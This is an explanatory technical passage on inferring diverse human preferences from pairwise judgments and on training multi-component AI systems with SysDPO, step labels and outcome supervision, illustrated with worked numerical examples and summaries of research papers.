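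We need much less if judges fall into a few types. In a *latent class model*, each judge belongs to one of r hidden types, and judges of the same type answer each question with the same probabilities. We can pool answers within a type without knowing which judges belong to it.

Suppose each judge in the split pool chooses between a long and a standard list on two questions. A judge's two choices agree 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if nobody cared about sources. These pairs of choices show that judges differ but not how they differ, because the same figures would result if a fifth of the judges chose the long list 96 percent of the time and the rest chose it 38 percent of the time.

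A third answer from each judge distinguishes these pools. In the evenly split pool, 20.5 percent of judges choose the long list all three times, compared with 22.4 percent in the other pool. We would need around 2,000 judges to detect a difference this small.

Joseph Kruskal proved the general condition in the 1970s. For each question, write a table with one row per type, giving the probability of each possible answer. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Three answers identify the size of each type and all its answer probabilities if

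I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

With two types, the ranks must add up to 6. A yes-or-no question contributes 2 if the types answer it differently and 1 if they answer it alike, so the types must differ on all three questions. The answers must also be independent given the judge's type. A judge who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it breaks this condition, which is a reason to vary the reports rather than ask the same question three times.

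Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extend the result to more types by bundling answers. Two yes-or-no answers have four possible patterns, so they can be treated as one answer to a question with four options. With four types, two bundles of two answers and one single answer contribute 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, the minimum Kruskal's condition requires. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no answers per judge are enough for r types, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three answers for two types, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. If each answer is a choice among three options, three answers are enough for three types.

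These results hold generically, so there are exceptions. For example, if two types answer every question alike, nothing can reveal their separate sizes. The method also assumes that we know how many types there are.

Counting equations and unknowns is not a safe substitute for these theorems. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three types and four yes-or-no answers in which infinitely many combinations of the unknowns fit the same data, even though there are 14 unknowns and the answers provide 15 independent percentages. This happens because the model can produce only a 13-dimensional set of those percentages.

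Finding types doesn't guarantee much better predictions, either. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated judges from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 answers each. Compared with a single model for everyone, EM-DPO raised accuracy from 68.1 to 71.0 percent for British judges but lowered it from 73.2 to 71.5 percent for Indonesian ones.

### Two types and one anonymous answer each

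If there are exactly two types of judge, pairwise judgments are usually enough to recover each type's utilities, even with no record of which judgments came from the same person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identified when judges compare at least five items, without assuming any particular structure for either type's utilities.

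Five reports give ten pairwise percentages and nine unknowns: four utility gaps for each of the two types of judge, and the share of judges who belong to the first type. Having more percentages than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite the problem as a system of polynomial equations. They prove that if one suitably well-behaved set of values has a unique solution (apart from swapping the names of the types), then almost all sets of values do. They then use algebra software to verify one such case.

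The split pool is one of the exceptions, because its two types have exactly opposite utilities. Unequal shares don't help, as the 60/40 pool showed, but almost any small change to one type's utilities would break the symmetry.

Whether opposite tastes are a serious problem depends on how many types of judge there are. With two types, exact opposites would be a coincidence. If the weights follow a bell curve that extends to both sides of zero, every judge has counterparts with the opposite weights, so some cancellation is unavoidable.

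Weights that nearly cancel are also a practical problem. If half of the judges put a weight of 1 on sources and the other half put −1.1, about 49 percent choose the long list over the standard one. Distinguishing this pool from one in which nobody cares about sources would take about 10,000 judgments of this pair, and identifying the two types of judge would take far more.

Richer answers can remove the exceptions. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, study the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In this model, a judge picks a favorite by the logit formula, then a favorite from what remains, and so on. They prove that any mixture of two types can be identified either from choices from sets of two, three and four options or from rankings of each judge's top three.

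Identifying more types requires more options. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that even complete rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options don't always identify k types. An earlier analysis of an Irish election found four voting blocs from rankings of five candidates. Identifying four types without exception would take at least eight candidates, and Zhao and colleagues' proof of generic identification, which allows for exceptions, requires at least six. They therefore warn that a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

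These mixture results hold for any utilities as long as there are only a few types, whereas Fox and colleagues' theorem on three-way choices holds for any distribution of weights as long as utility is linear in known features.

### What a 50/50 split can mean

An even split can also arise without any lasting differences between judges. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three situations. Every judge may be equally torn and answer differently on different days. Half the judges may always prefer one report and half the other. Or no judge may have a preference, and they choose at random because the form requires an answer.

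They describe each comparison with three numbers. If a choice of the first report counts as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, then

- μ is the average answer,
- τ is the variance between judges in their own long-run average answers, which measures lasting disagreement,
- α is the share of non-answers, such as ties or refusals, that a forced choice would hide.

Anonymous pairwise judgments determine only μ, even if we assume that people without a preference toss a fair coin. For a given μ, the data are consistent with any α up to 1 − |μ| and any τ up to 1 − α − μ². When the judgments split evenly, μ is 0, so α and τ can take any values from 0 to 1 that sum to at most 1.

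Asking the same judge twice identifies τ. It equals twice the difference between how often two different judges disagree and how often one judge contradicts themselves. In the split pool, these rates are 50 percent and 39 percent, so τ is about 0.21. Letting judges abstain identifies α directly. Identifying all three numbers requires both additions.

What developers should do depends on this distinction. If judges are merely inconsistent, averaging more answers will help. If they disagree permanently, the retriever could learn each reader's preferred length. If most have no preference, developers could use the cheaper list or ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a similar choice between averaging out noise, personalizing, and asking further questions. Their decision rule did little better than chance when it had only anonymous judgments, and it was reliable in all three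 situations only when it had both repeated judgments and abstentions.

The average answer μ is also different from average utility. Suppose four fifths of judges prefer source set B by a utility difference of 1, and the rest prefer A by 6. Judges then choose B about 59 percent of the time, although A's average utility is higher by 0.4. The percentage would be the same if everyone preferred B by about 0.34. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which option has the highest average utility. The earlier method of comparing nearly identical reports avoids this problem only because it assumes linear utilities, so the weights estimated from small differences also apply to large ones.

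DPO doesn't maximize average utility in such a population either. With unlimited data, it ranks responses by how often people prefer them to the others in the dataset, like the fitted model that reversed a majority preference. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of judge, in which raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. They also estimated utilities from 1,519 Pew opinion survey questions and found that changing the mix of options people compare could alter the ranking for 306 of the questions.

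If developers know the types and can have every type judge each comparison, they can recover average utility from the unanimous cases. Suppose there are five equally common types, and let Δ₁ to Δ₅ be the amounts by which they prefer B to A. The odds that all five choose B rather than all choosing A are the product of their separate odds, so the log-odds are Δ₁ + … + Δ₅. In the example above, the sum is 4 × 1 − 6 = −2, so 88 percent of unanimous panels choose A.

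But only about one panel in 170 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of judge, any method that trains directly on the judgments, as DPO does, and reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids discarding these comparisons, but requires more training and storage. Two answers from the same judge are enough to estimate how much utilities vary and so correct part of DPO's error.

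### Anchor questions for noise and level

So far the amount of noise has been the same for every report. It may not be. Readers might agree closely about a routine summary and vary widely in their reactions to an unusual one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each response both a mean utility r and a standard deviation s. With normal noise, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

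Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. As before, pairwise judgments leave the constant and the scale undetermined, and the scale now applies to every r and s together.

They solve this by asking two *anchor questions* about each response on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. If the threshold for "acceptable" is set at 0 and the threshold for "excellent" at 2, the percentages of judges who answer yes to each question determine the two unknowns, r and s. For example, if 84 percent of judges call a report acceptable and 16 percent call it excellent, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so r = 1 and s = 1. If the figures are 69 and 31 percent, the thresholds lie only half a standard deviation from the mean, so r is still 1 but s is 2.

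Anchors could also help with the constant that pairwise judgments leave undetermined for each question. If "acceptable" means the same for every question, reports on different questions share a scale. This is a substantial assumption, since people may expect more from an answer to an easy question. Judges may also have different standards, in which case s includes that variation. The value of s also doesn't show whether judges differ permanently or are individually inconsistent, so repeated questions are still needed.

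Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better downstream training on four datasets with divided preferences. Their anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the results don't show how consistently people would answer such questions.

### Nonlinear tastes and self-selected judges

The theorem on three-way choices assumes that a judge who gains one unit of utility from moving from a short list of sources to a standard one gains another unit from moving to a long one. Many readers presumably want some sources but not forty. Developers can allow for this by adding the square of the length as another feature, because utility only has to be linear in the features, not in the length, but they have to know which features to include. Chidambaram and colleagues leave identification for more general utilities as an open question. This question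 matters because reward models are usually neural networks that learn their own features.

The other unresolved difficulty arises when judges' tastes are related to the outputs they see. Suppose a system has learned to offer long lists mainly to judges who like them, so that 90 percent of the comparisons between long and standard lists come from those judges. About 68 percent of the judgments will favor the long list, even though the population is evenly split. Fang and colleagues note in their survey of the Bradley-Terry model that standard analyses assume the choice of what to compare is unrelated to the utilities, and that this assumption may not hold for real comparison data.

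*Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) discusses an extension for data with this kind of dependence, but developers who control the system can instead randomize the list length for some of the reports, as in a conjoint experiment. Randomizing the length does not remove the link between judges' tastes and the questions they ask. If specialists ask most of the technical questions, judgments of the resulting reports will reflect what specialists want from the retriever, and other readers of those reports may want something else.

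## Training all components on whole-system preferences: SysDPO

Even if a single utility describes all the judges, developers still need a way to train a retriever and a writer on it. They could try to work out each component's objective and train the components separately. SysDPO, which Wang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, instead applies DPO to all the components together, using only judgments of final outputs.

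Wang and colleagues give an example of why training components separately may not be enough. They asked GPT-4 to have the image generator DALL-E draw a cat becoming progressively angrier. In one attempt, GPT-4 wrote captions for a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat, and DALL-E followed each caption accurately. There was little wrong with either component's work on its own, but the three images together didn't show a clear progression.

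Developers usually train connected networks by passing gradients backward from the final output, but gradients can't pass through a caption or a list of sources.

### One probability for the whole system

SysDPO represents a system as a directed graph without loops. Each intermediate or final output is a node, and arrows run to it from everything its component received. The probability of a complete run is then the product of one factor for each output. If the retriever turns question x into sources y, and the writer turns both into report z, this gives

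p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) · p₂(z | x, y).

DPO needs only the probability of an output under the system in training and under a fixed reference system. *SysDPO-Direct*, which requires a record of the intermediate outputs, uses the probability of the whole run. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

S(y, z) = log[p₁(y | x) / p₁ref(y | x)] + log[p₂(z | x, y) / p₂ref(z | x, y)].

If readers prefer report z to z′, the loss for that pair is −log σ(β·S(y, z) − β·S(y′, z′)), where σ is the logistic function. Each term in S involves only one component, so gradients don't have to pass backward through the text.

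The loss raises the log-probability of a preferred report's sources and of its writing with the same weight, so it doesn't divide the credit between them. If a reader chose a report for its prose, the retriever still becomes more likely to return its sources. Other judgments can correct this only if similar prose also appears with different sources.

*SysDPO-Sampling* is for datasets that contain only final outputs. It uses the probability of the report, summed over all the sources that could have led to it:

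p(z | x) = Σ_y p₁(y | x) · p₂(z | x, y).

The sum has too many terms to compute, so Wang and colleagues keep a few probable but distinct intermediate outputs and generate new ones after every training step. These intermediate outputs don't have to come from the system, because training only requires calculating how likely the system would be to produce them.

This loss assigns credit according to the writer's current behavior. Suppose the retriever returns source sets A and B equally often. If the writer is three times as likely to produce the preferred report from B as from A, and equally likely to produce the rejected report from either, training shifts the retriever toward B. If the writer ignores its sources, the retriever gets no training signal.

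### Perfect alignment

Wang and colleagues call a system *β-perfectly aligned* if, for any two final outputs,

odds that judges prefer z to z′ = [p(z | x) / p(z′ | x)]^β.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that p(z | x) is proportional to exp(r(x, z)/β), where r is system-level utility. Suppose 73 percent of readers prefer one report to another. A perfectly aligned system still sometimes produces the worse report, but it produces the better one 2.7 times as often if β is 1, and 7.4 times as often if β is 0.5.

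Ordinary DPO reaches this distribution if the judgments are unlimited and the reference model gives every output the same probability. Wang and colleagues prove the same for SysDPO-Direct if they also assume that every combination of intermediate and final outputs has a positive probability of appearing in the training data. They connect this assumption to their claim that nobody can compare two intermediate outputs directly. Without such comparisons, the data must include the results of many different intermediate outputs.

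For SysDPO-Sampling, the corresponding result follows from the one for ordinary DPO, provided that training uses the full sum.

### Many pairs of components produce the same reports

The theorem concerns the final output. Wang and colleagues don't use it to work out each component's objective, but some further results can be derived from the losses.

Take SysDPO-Sampling with β = 1 and only two possible reports, one good and one bad. If readers prefer the good report 70 percent of the time, a perfectly aligned system produces it 70 percent of the time. All of these systems do so:

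| Retriever delivers | Good reports from A | Good reports from B | Good reports overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| A and B equally often | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Always A | 70% | Any percentage | 70% |
| Always B | Any percentage | 70% | 70% |

The overall percentage in the top row is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The loss depends only on the overall percentage, so it is the same for all four systems, and more judgments can't distinguish them. But B has the higher local value in the top row, while A has the higher local value in the row below. In the remaining rows, the local value of the unused sources could be almost anything.

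The retriever in the top row could raise the share of good reports to 90 percent by always delivering B, but this would increase the loss because the target at this β is 70 percent. A smaller β would raise the target (to 97 percent at β = 0.25), but different pairs of components could still reach it.

### When the loss makes the intermediate output random

SysDPO-Direct does single out one pair of components, though not a useful one. With a uniform reference, its optimum satisfies

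[p(y, z | x) / p(y′, z′ | x)]^β = exp(r(x, z) − r(x, z′)).

The right-hand side doesn't contain y or y′, because readers judge only the report. Changing the sources on the left therefore can't change the ratio, so every set of sources must be equally probable alongside a given report. If there are N possible sets,

p(y, z | x) = exp(r(x, z)/β) / (N·Z(x)),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The sources are then uniformly random and independent of the report. In the example, the retriever picks A or B at random and the writer produces a good report 70 percent of the time from either.

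If the possible sources included a cake recipe, the retriever would return it as often as a relevant journal article. Wang and colleagues interpret the optimum as a system that has learned to extract enough information from any intermediate output. But if the report is independent of the sources, the writer extracts nothing from them.

This optimum is possible only if the writer receives the question. A writer that receives only the sources follows p₂(z | y), which can't change with x, but the optimal report probabilities must change with x. The image system has this structure, since its image generator receives captions but not the user's request.

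In a small example of how badly this can fail, half of the users ask for a calm cat and half for an angry one. A language model passes the word "calm" or "angry" to an image generator, which draws one of the two cats. Users prefer the right image 88 percent of the time, and β is 1. If the language model always passes on the right word and the generator follows it 88 percent of the time, the final images are perfectly aligned.

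Now suppose the training data contains every combination of word and image equally often. For a request for a calm cat, a calm image follows "calm" as often as "angry", so it counts equally in favor of both words. The language model therefore doesn't learn to prefer the right word, and the generator gets no other information about what the user wants. The SysDPO-Direct loss is lowest when both components choose at random, which makes only half of the images right. The perfectly aligned system has an infinite loss because it gives zero probability to runs with the wrong word.

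The varied data that the theorem requires would therefore ruin this system. The damage is less severe in real training because the recorded captions usually reflect the request and the reference isn't uniform.

### What the reference model adds

In practice, the reference is usually the system before preference training. The optimum of SysDPO-Direct is then the standard DPO solution applied to whole runs:

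p(y, z | x) = p_ref(y, z | x) · exp(r(x, z)/β) / Z(x).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets such a formula as an update with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that it applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic checks of correctness.

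Summing over reports gives the retriever's part of the solution:

p₁(y | x) = p₁ref(y | x) · E_ref[exp(r(x, z)/β) | x, y] / Z(x).

The average is over the reports that the *reference* writer would produce from sources y. The retriever thus keeps its original tendency to choose each set of sources, adjusted for how well those sources work with the reference writer.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula for the steps of a single model's response. It also shows that β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)] lies between the average reward and the highest possible reward, close to the average when β is large and to the highest when β is small. When the formula is applied to a retriever, a large β therefore gives the retriever's ordinary local value with the reference writer.

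This can change which sources the retriever learns to prefer. In the earlier example, reports based on encyclopedia entries had a utility of 2.5, and the present writer's reports based on journal articles averaged 2. Suppose a quarter of the journal reports are well written and have a utility of 3.5, while the rest have a utility of 1.5. The formula then values the sources as follows:

| β | Journal articles | Encyclopedia entries |
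|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.50 |
| Close to 0 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

At β = 0.5, the retriever shifts toward journal articles, even though the current writer produces worse reports from them on average. The shift makes sense because the writer is also being trained, and at the optimum 95 percent of the reports it writes from journal articles are good. Joint training can therefore get the system out of a state where the retriever avoids journal articles and the writer never learns to use them. This requires the current writer to write well from journal articles at least some of the time.

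But β is a training setting that can't be inferred from readers' judgments. The same judgments lead to a preference for one kind of source at β = 0.5 and for the other at β = 5.

The result also depends on the reference, which is the retriever's behavior before training. If the retriever initially delivers the two kinds of sources equally often, it delivers journal articles 66 percent of the time after training at β = 0.5. If it initially delivers journal articles 10 percent of the time, it delivers them 18 percent of the time after training with the same β and utilities.

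In principle, developers could reverse the calculation and use β·log(p₁/p₁ref) to compare the value of two sets of sources. Yuan and colleagues use this kind of ratio to score steps in mathematical solutions without step labels. But their formula holds for any trained model and reference model because it defines the reward in terms of those two models. These values would reflect what readers want only if training had captured readers' utilities for the reports that each set of sources could lead to.

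In SysDPO-Sampling, the reference does less to determine the components. The method's optimum fixes only the distribution of final reports, so different pairs of components remain equally good, as in the 70 percent example. Which pair training finds depends on where it starts and how the optimization proceeds.

### Three images in the right order

Wang and colleagues tested SysDPO-Direct on a task like the one with the angry cat. An instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B wrote three captions, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew an image from each. The images were supposed to show a steady increase in some attribute, such as brightness or coldness.

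To build the training data, GPT-4 wrote 250 requests for each of 40 attributes. For each request, the researchers generated four sequences of images with a newer version of Stable Diffusion and compared every pair. (They put the total at 6,000 comparisons, although these figures would give 60,000.) An image-scoring model measured the attribute in each image as a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the sequence with the higher value of

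q = a₃ − a₁ − |a₂ − (a₁ + a₃)/2|

won. This score rewards a large increase with the middle image halfway between the others. For example, attribute values of 0, 0.5 and 1 score 1, while 0, 1 and 0.9 score 0.35.

The comparisons contained no human judgments and no noise, so they provided only a ranking. The theorem's Bradley-Terry assumption therefore doesn't hold here. The image generator also doesn't provide the exact probability of an image, so Wang and colleagues minimized an upper bound on the loss, based on how well the generator predicts noise added to images.

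| System | Average q | Images in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.20 | 32% |
| Only the image generator trained | −0.03 | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 0.23 | 65% |
| Both trained | 0.25 | 73% |
| Untrained, best of four attempts | 0.16 | 67% |

A random ordering of three images would be correct about 17 percent of the time. Joint training did much better than chance. It also beat choosing the best of four attempts by the untrained system, a method that requires running the scoring model every time someone uses the system.

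Most of the improvement came from the language model. Training it alone raised the percentage of correct sequences by 33 points, and training the other component alone raised it by 6. Together, these gains nearly equal the 41 points gained from joint training. But the separate gains in q, 0.43 and 0.17, add up to 0.60, which is more than the joint gain of 0.45.

Even if the gains from training each model alone added up exactly to the gain from training both, that wouldn't establish part-worths for captions and images. The comparisons vary which models were trained, not the captions and images themselves, and the language model trained alone may write different captions from the one trained with the image generator.

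### A draft and a revision

The other main experiment tested SysDPO-Sampling on two separately trained copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model. The first drafted an answer, and the second saw the question and the draft and wrote the final answer. The training data were a public set of questions with preferred and rejected answers, but no drafts. Wang and colleagues say the set has 129,000 pairs, whereas a tutorial by Argilla, which makes tools for building datasets, says 12,859.

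The researchers set aside 193 questions for testing. GPT-4 Turbo judged each system's answers against the dataset's preferred answers and against those of the original pair of models, which had only received prompts on how to work together.

| System | Wins against dataset answers | Wins against original system |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 12.8% | |
| Only the drafter trained | 16.0% | 60.4% |
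| Each model trained separately with DPO | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| Only the reviser trained | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Both trained with SysDPO | 19.8% | 66.4% |

Separate training used the dataset's answers as targets for both models, so the drafter learned to write good final answers, which aren't necessarily the most useful drafts. Wang and colleagues note that the two jobs are similar, which should favor separate training. They expect separate training to do worse when components have more distinct roles.

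SysDPO clearly improves on the original system, but its advantage over separate training is less certain. Measured against the dataset answers, that advantage is 3.2 points, or about six of the 193 questions, and the standard error of a single win rate near 20 percent is about three points. Win rates also varied between comparisons, with what appears to be the same SysDPO setup beating the original system 66.4 percent of the time in one and 68.5 percent in another.

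That comparison tested ways of choosing drafts for the approximate sum. Deliberately varied drafts did slightly better than random ones, with win rates of about 68 percent against 66 to 67 percent. Using four drafts was no better than using two. Random drafts were often nearly identical. For a question about a film, two random drafts named the same character, while the varied pair included one that said the question couldn't be answered. Varying the drafts can also introduce mistakes. For example, one draft changed a restaurant's price range from £20–25 to £18–22.

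Training only the drafter improved performance quickly, but performance peaked around step 10 and then fluctuated. It peaked around step 40 when only the reviser was trained, and around step 55 with joint training. Performance then fell slightly in all three cases, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be due to overoptimization. They also trained a system with two drafters and a model that combined their answers, and this system beat its untrained version 58 percent of the time.

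### Good teamwork without recovered objectives

These results support joint training as a way to improve a system, but they don't show what a drafter should optimize. The reviser also sees the question, so it could learn to answer the question itself and ignore the draft, and the win rate would still rise.

A simple check is to remove the earlier component after training. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* with a "Thinker", which reasons about a math problem, and a "Solver", which answers it. They argue that a shared final reward can't show which message helped. Their training method therefore also gives the Thinker credit for the difference between the joint result and the Solver's result alone. Without the Thinker, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 61.0 to 56.4 percent for one model, from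 53.4 to 52.0 for another and from 77.6 to 76.0 for a third. The largest drop is good evidence that the Solver used the Thinker's messages, but the other two are differences of only seven and eight problems in single runs.

The way components divide the work can change greatly while final accuracy barely changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a planning agent and a reasoning agent trained together on whether the final answer was correct. They measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's steps and seeing how much the predictions for the next step changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero as it began to copy or summarize the planner's text. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent afterward, a difference of three problems.

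Zhang and colleagues trace part of this "lazy agent" behavior to a flaw in the training formula that favored runs with fewer turns. They corrected the flaw, rewarded influence and let the reasoning agent discard earlier mistakes, which raised accuracy above 78 percent. So joint training doesn't have to produce lazy agents, but we can't tell from a correct final answer which agent did the work.

Components can also come to depend on an arbitrary *convention*, which *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes as a feature of two agents' joint behavior that is enough for them to coordinate once they know it. For example, one training run might produce a retriever that always delivers B and a writer that succeeds 70 percent of the time with B but only 20 percent with A. Another run might produce the same pair with A and B reversed. Both systems would satisfy readers equally well, but if developers swapped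 the retrievers, success would fall to 20 percent in both. *ConventionPlay* identifies conventions by swapping agents' partners in this way and measuring how well each pair performs.

Some developers therefore add a separate objective for each component. *Optimas* learns a local reward for each one, while *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a component's own reward with a share of the final reward. The memory system extracts facts from long conversations, summarizes the user's preferences, and retrieves relevant memories to answer questions. On a test of memory for personal details, it answered 64 to 70 percent of questions correctly with a Qwen model, compared with 59 to 60 percent for the best earlier system at each conversation length. But the extractor's reward measures how much of the relevant evidence it captured, so someone has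 to specify which parts of the conversation are relevant, because they can't be identified from the final answer alone.

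## Labels on intermediate steps: when final results are not enough

Marking the relevant parts of a conversation for that memory system's extractor provides an *intermediate label*, a judgment given directly on an intermediate output or step. Researchers have studied these labels most closely in chains of reasoning, such as solutions to math problems, and in agents that call one tool after another. They call training on the final result alone *outcome supervision*, and training on a label for each step *process supervision*. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two on math problems in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that step labels substantially improved mathematical reasoning.

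Labeling intermediate steps takes a lot of work because someone has to read every step. The labels could justify that work by providing information that no number of final results would, or by providing the same information in fewer runs. The difference matters in long chains, where final results may be enough in principle, but only with more runs than anyone could collect.

### Step labels in tool use and mathematics

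In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model trained to score whole runs with one trained to score each step. They used each model to choose the best of several attempts at a question that required a chain of tool calls, such as a web search followed by a calculation. The step-level model chose correct attempts more often, by 19 percent for attempts from a base language model and 11 percent for attempts from a fine-tuned one. Another language model supplied the step labels for training, so part of the gain may come from information about the tasks that this model added.

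Step labels can also improve the agent itself. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents to analyze data and reports accuracy of 78.7 and 64.8 percent on two tests with step rewards, higher than with final results alone. Training on final results stalled after about 200 training steps, when the agent had settled into a narrow range of behavior.

GRPO, a common training method for reasoning models, can stall for a simpler reason. It generates a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average, and the reward provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will fail every attempt in a group of eight 85 percent of the time.

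In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model initially failed every attempt at 42 percent of the problems in one math dataset and 79 percent in a harder one. A round of ordinary training lowered these figures by only about two points. Their method uses scores for intermediate steps when every attempt in a group fails, and final results when some attempts succeed and others fail. Across six benchmarks, it improved average accuracy by about 12 percent for this model and 20 percent for a smaller one.

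These experiments show that step labels help at realistic budgets. Final results may still contain the necessary information, since even a model that succeeds 2 percent of the time eventually produces successes to learn from.

### What totals can teach about steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions final results are nearly as good as step labels. They assume that each step of a run earns a reward that depends only on the current situation and the action, and that the final result is the sum of these rewards. The learner sees every situation and action but only the total reward. Their method uses least squares to find the step rewards whose totals best fit the recorded totals, then trains on these estimates as if they were real step labels.

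The data also have to cover what the new policy will do. Let C be the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a given combination of situation and action to how often the old policy did. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two options. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is only 2. But the old policy had a 1-in-1,024 chance of producing the new policy's complete run, so an analysis that relies on complete runs would need far more data.

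With n runs and N candidate reward functions, the estimated value of a policy is wrong, with probability 1 − δ, by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n).

Under this bound, a chain twice as long needs at most eight times as many runs for the same accuracy, if C stays the same. Learning from step labels requires the same kind of coverage. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the chain.

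The theorem extends to pairwise judgments that follow the Bradley-Terry model, including training with DPO. The error bound is then multiplied by V·e^(2V), where V is the range of possible total utilities. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 1,200 when V is 3. When one report is much better than another, it wins almost every time, so the judgments contain little information about how much better it is.

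The theorem bounds the error in a policy's value, not the error in each step's reward. So here too, errors that amount to potential shaping go undetected, because shaping leaves the totals unchanged.

The proof shows why such errors do little harm to the policy. What happens after a situation depends only on the situation, not on how the run reached it. So if the estimated totals are accurate, the error accumulated before a common situation must be nearly the same however the run got there, and the later steps must cancel it. Developers can ignore these errors if they train the whole system on the sum, but not if they want to know the retriever's own payoff.

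### Making step rewards out of final results

Developers can also reward a step by its *Q-value*, the expected final result if the current policy continues from there. The Q-value of a component's output is its local value. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward for a reasoning step as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct answer, and sums the discounted rewards across steps.

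Jia and colleagues prove that adding Q-values can favor the wrong policy. Their example translates easily to the retriever and writer, with their numbers multiplied by six:

| | Careless writing | Careful writing |
|---|---|---|
| Sources A | 3 | 4 |
| Sources B | 0 | 6 |

The current system delivers B and always writes carelessly, so its reports are worth 0. The best system would deliver B and write carefully, and its reports would be worth 6. Because the current writer is careless, delivering A has a Q-value of 3 and delivering B has a Q-value of 0. The writing step's Q-value is the value of the report.

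If the system then trains on the sum of the two Q-values, A with careful writing scores 3 + 4 = 7, and B with careful writing scores 0 + 6 = 6. The system learns to produce a report worth 4 instead of 6, because the sum counts part of A's value twice.

Subtracting the result expected from the current system just before each step solves this. The difference is the step's *advantage*. Delivering A has an advantage of 3, and careful writing from A adds only 1, because the current writer would already have produced a report worth 3. Delivering B has an advantage of 0, and careful writing from B adds 6. The sums are now 4 and 6, which match the values of the reports. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantages can serve as step rewards. When a new policy takes the steps, the old policy's advantages add up, on average, to the new policy's value minus the old policy's value, which is a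 constant.

This works only for the sum. A retriever trained on its own advantage would choose A, which could keep the system from reaching the better combination, as with local value.

### Why early steps are hard to judge from the end

Outcome supervision looks much less promising in *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), which studies how much a final result reveals about an early step. Suppose an intermediate output is either sound or flawed, and each later step has a 5 percent chance of switching it to the other. After 10 more steps, a sound output leads to a good final result 67 percent of the time and a flawed one 33 percent of the time. After 50 steps, the figures are 50.3 and 49.7 percent, and detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of runs.

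The general result uses a contraction rate η, the largest fraction of the difference between two cases that can survive one step. (Emadi measures differences by chi-squared divergence.) In the example, η is 0.81. Let Δ² be the difference that an error makes immediately after the step where it occurs. If k steps follow, at most η^k·Δ² of that difference remains in the final result. Detecting the error with a combined rate ε of false alarms and misses then takes at least

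(1 − ε)² / (η^k · Δ²)

runs. Turning the formula around gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which n final results can still reveal an error:

H_crit ≈ ln(n·Δ²) / ln(1/η).

Emadi applies it to a 50-stage process for making semiconductors, with 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. If η is 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so final tests can't reliably assess the earliest stages. If η is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 stages, so no intermediate test is necessary.

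Extra wafers help little. At η = 0.85, doubling their number extends the horizon by only about four stages. Repeating runs from the same starting point helps even less, because their results tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, any number of repeats gives at most as much information as five independent runs.
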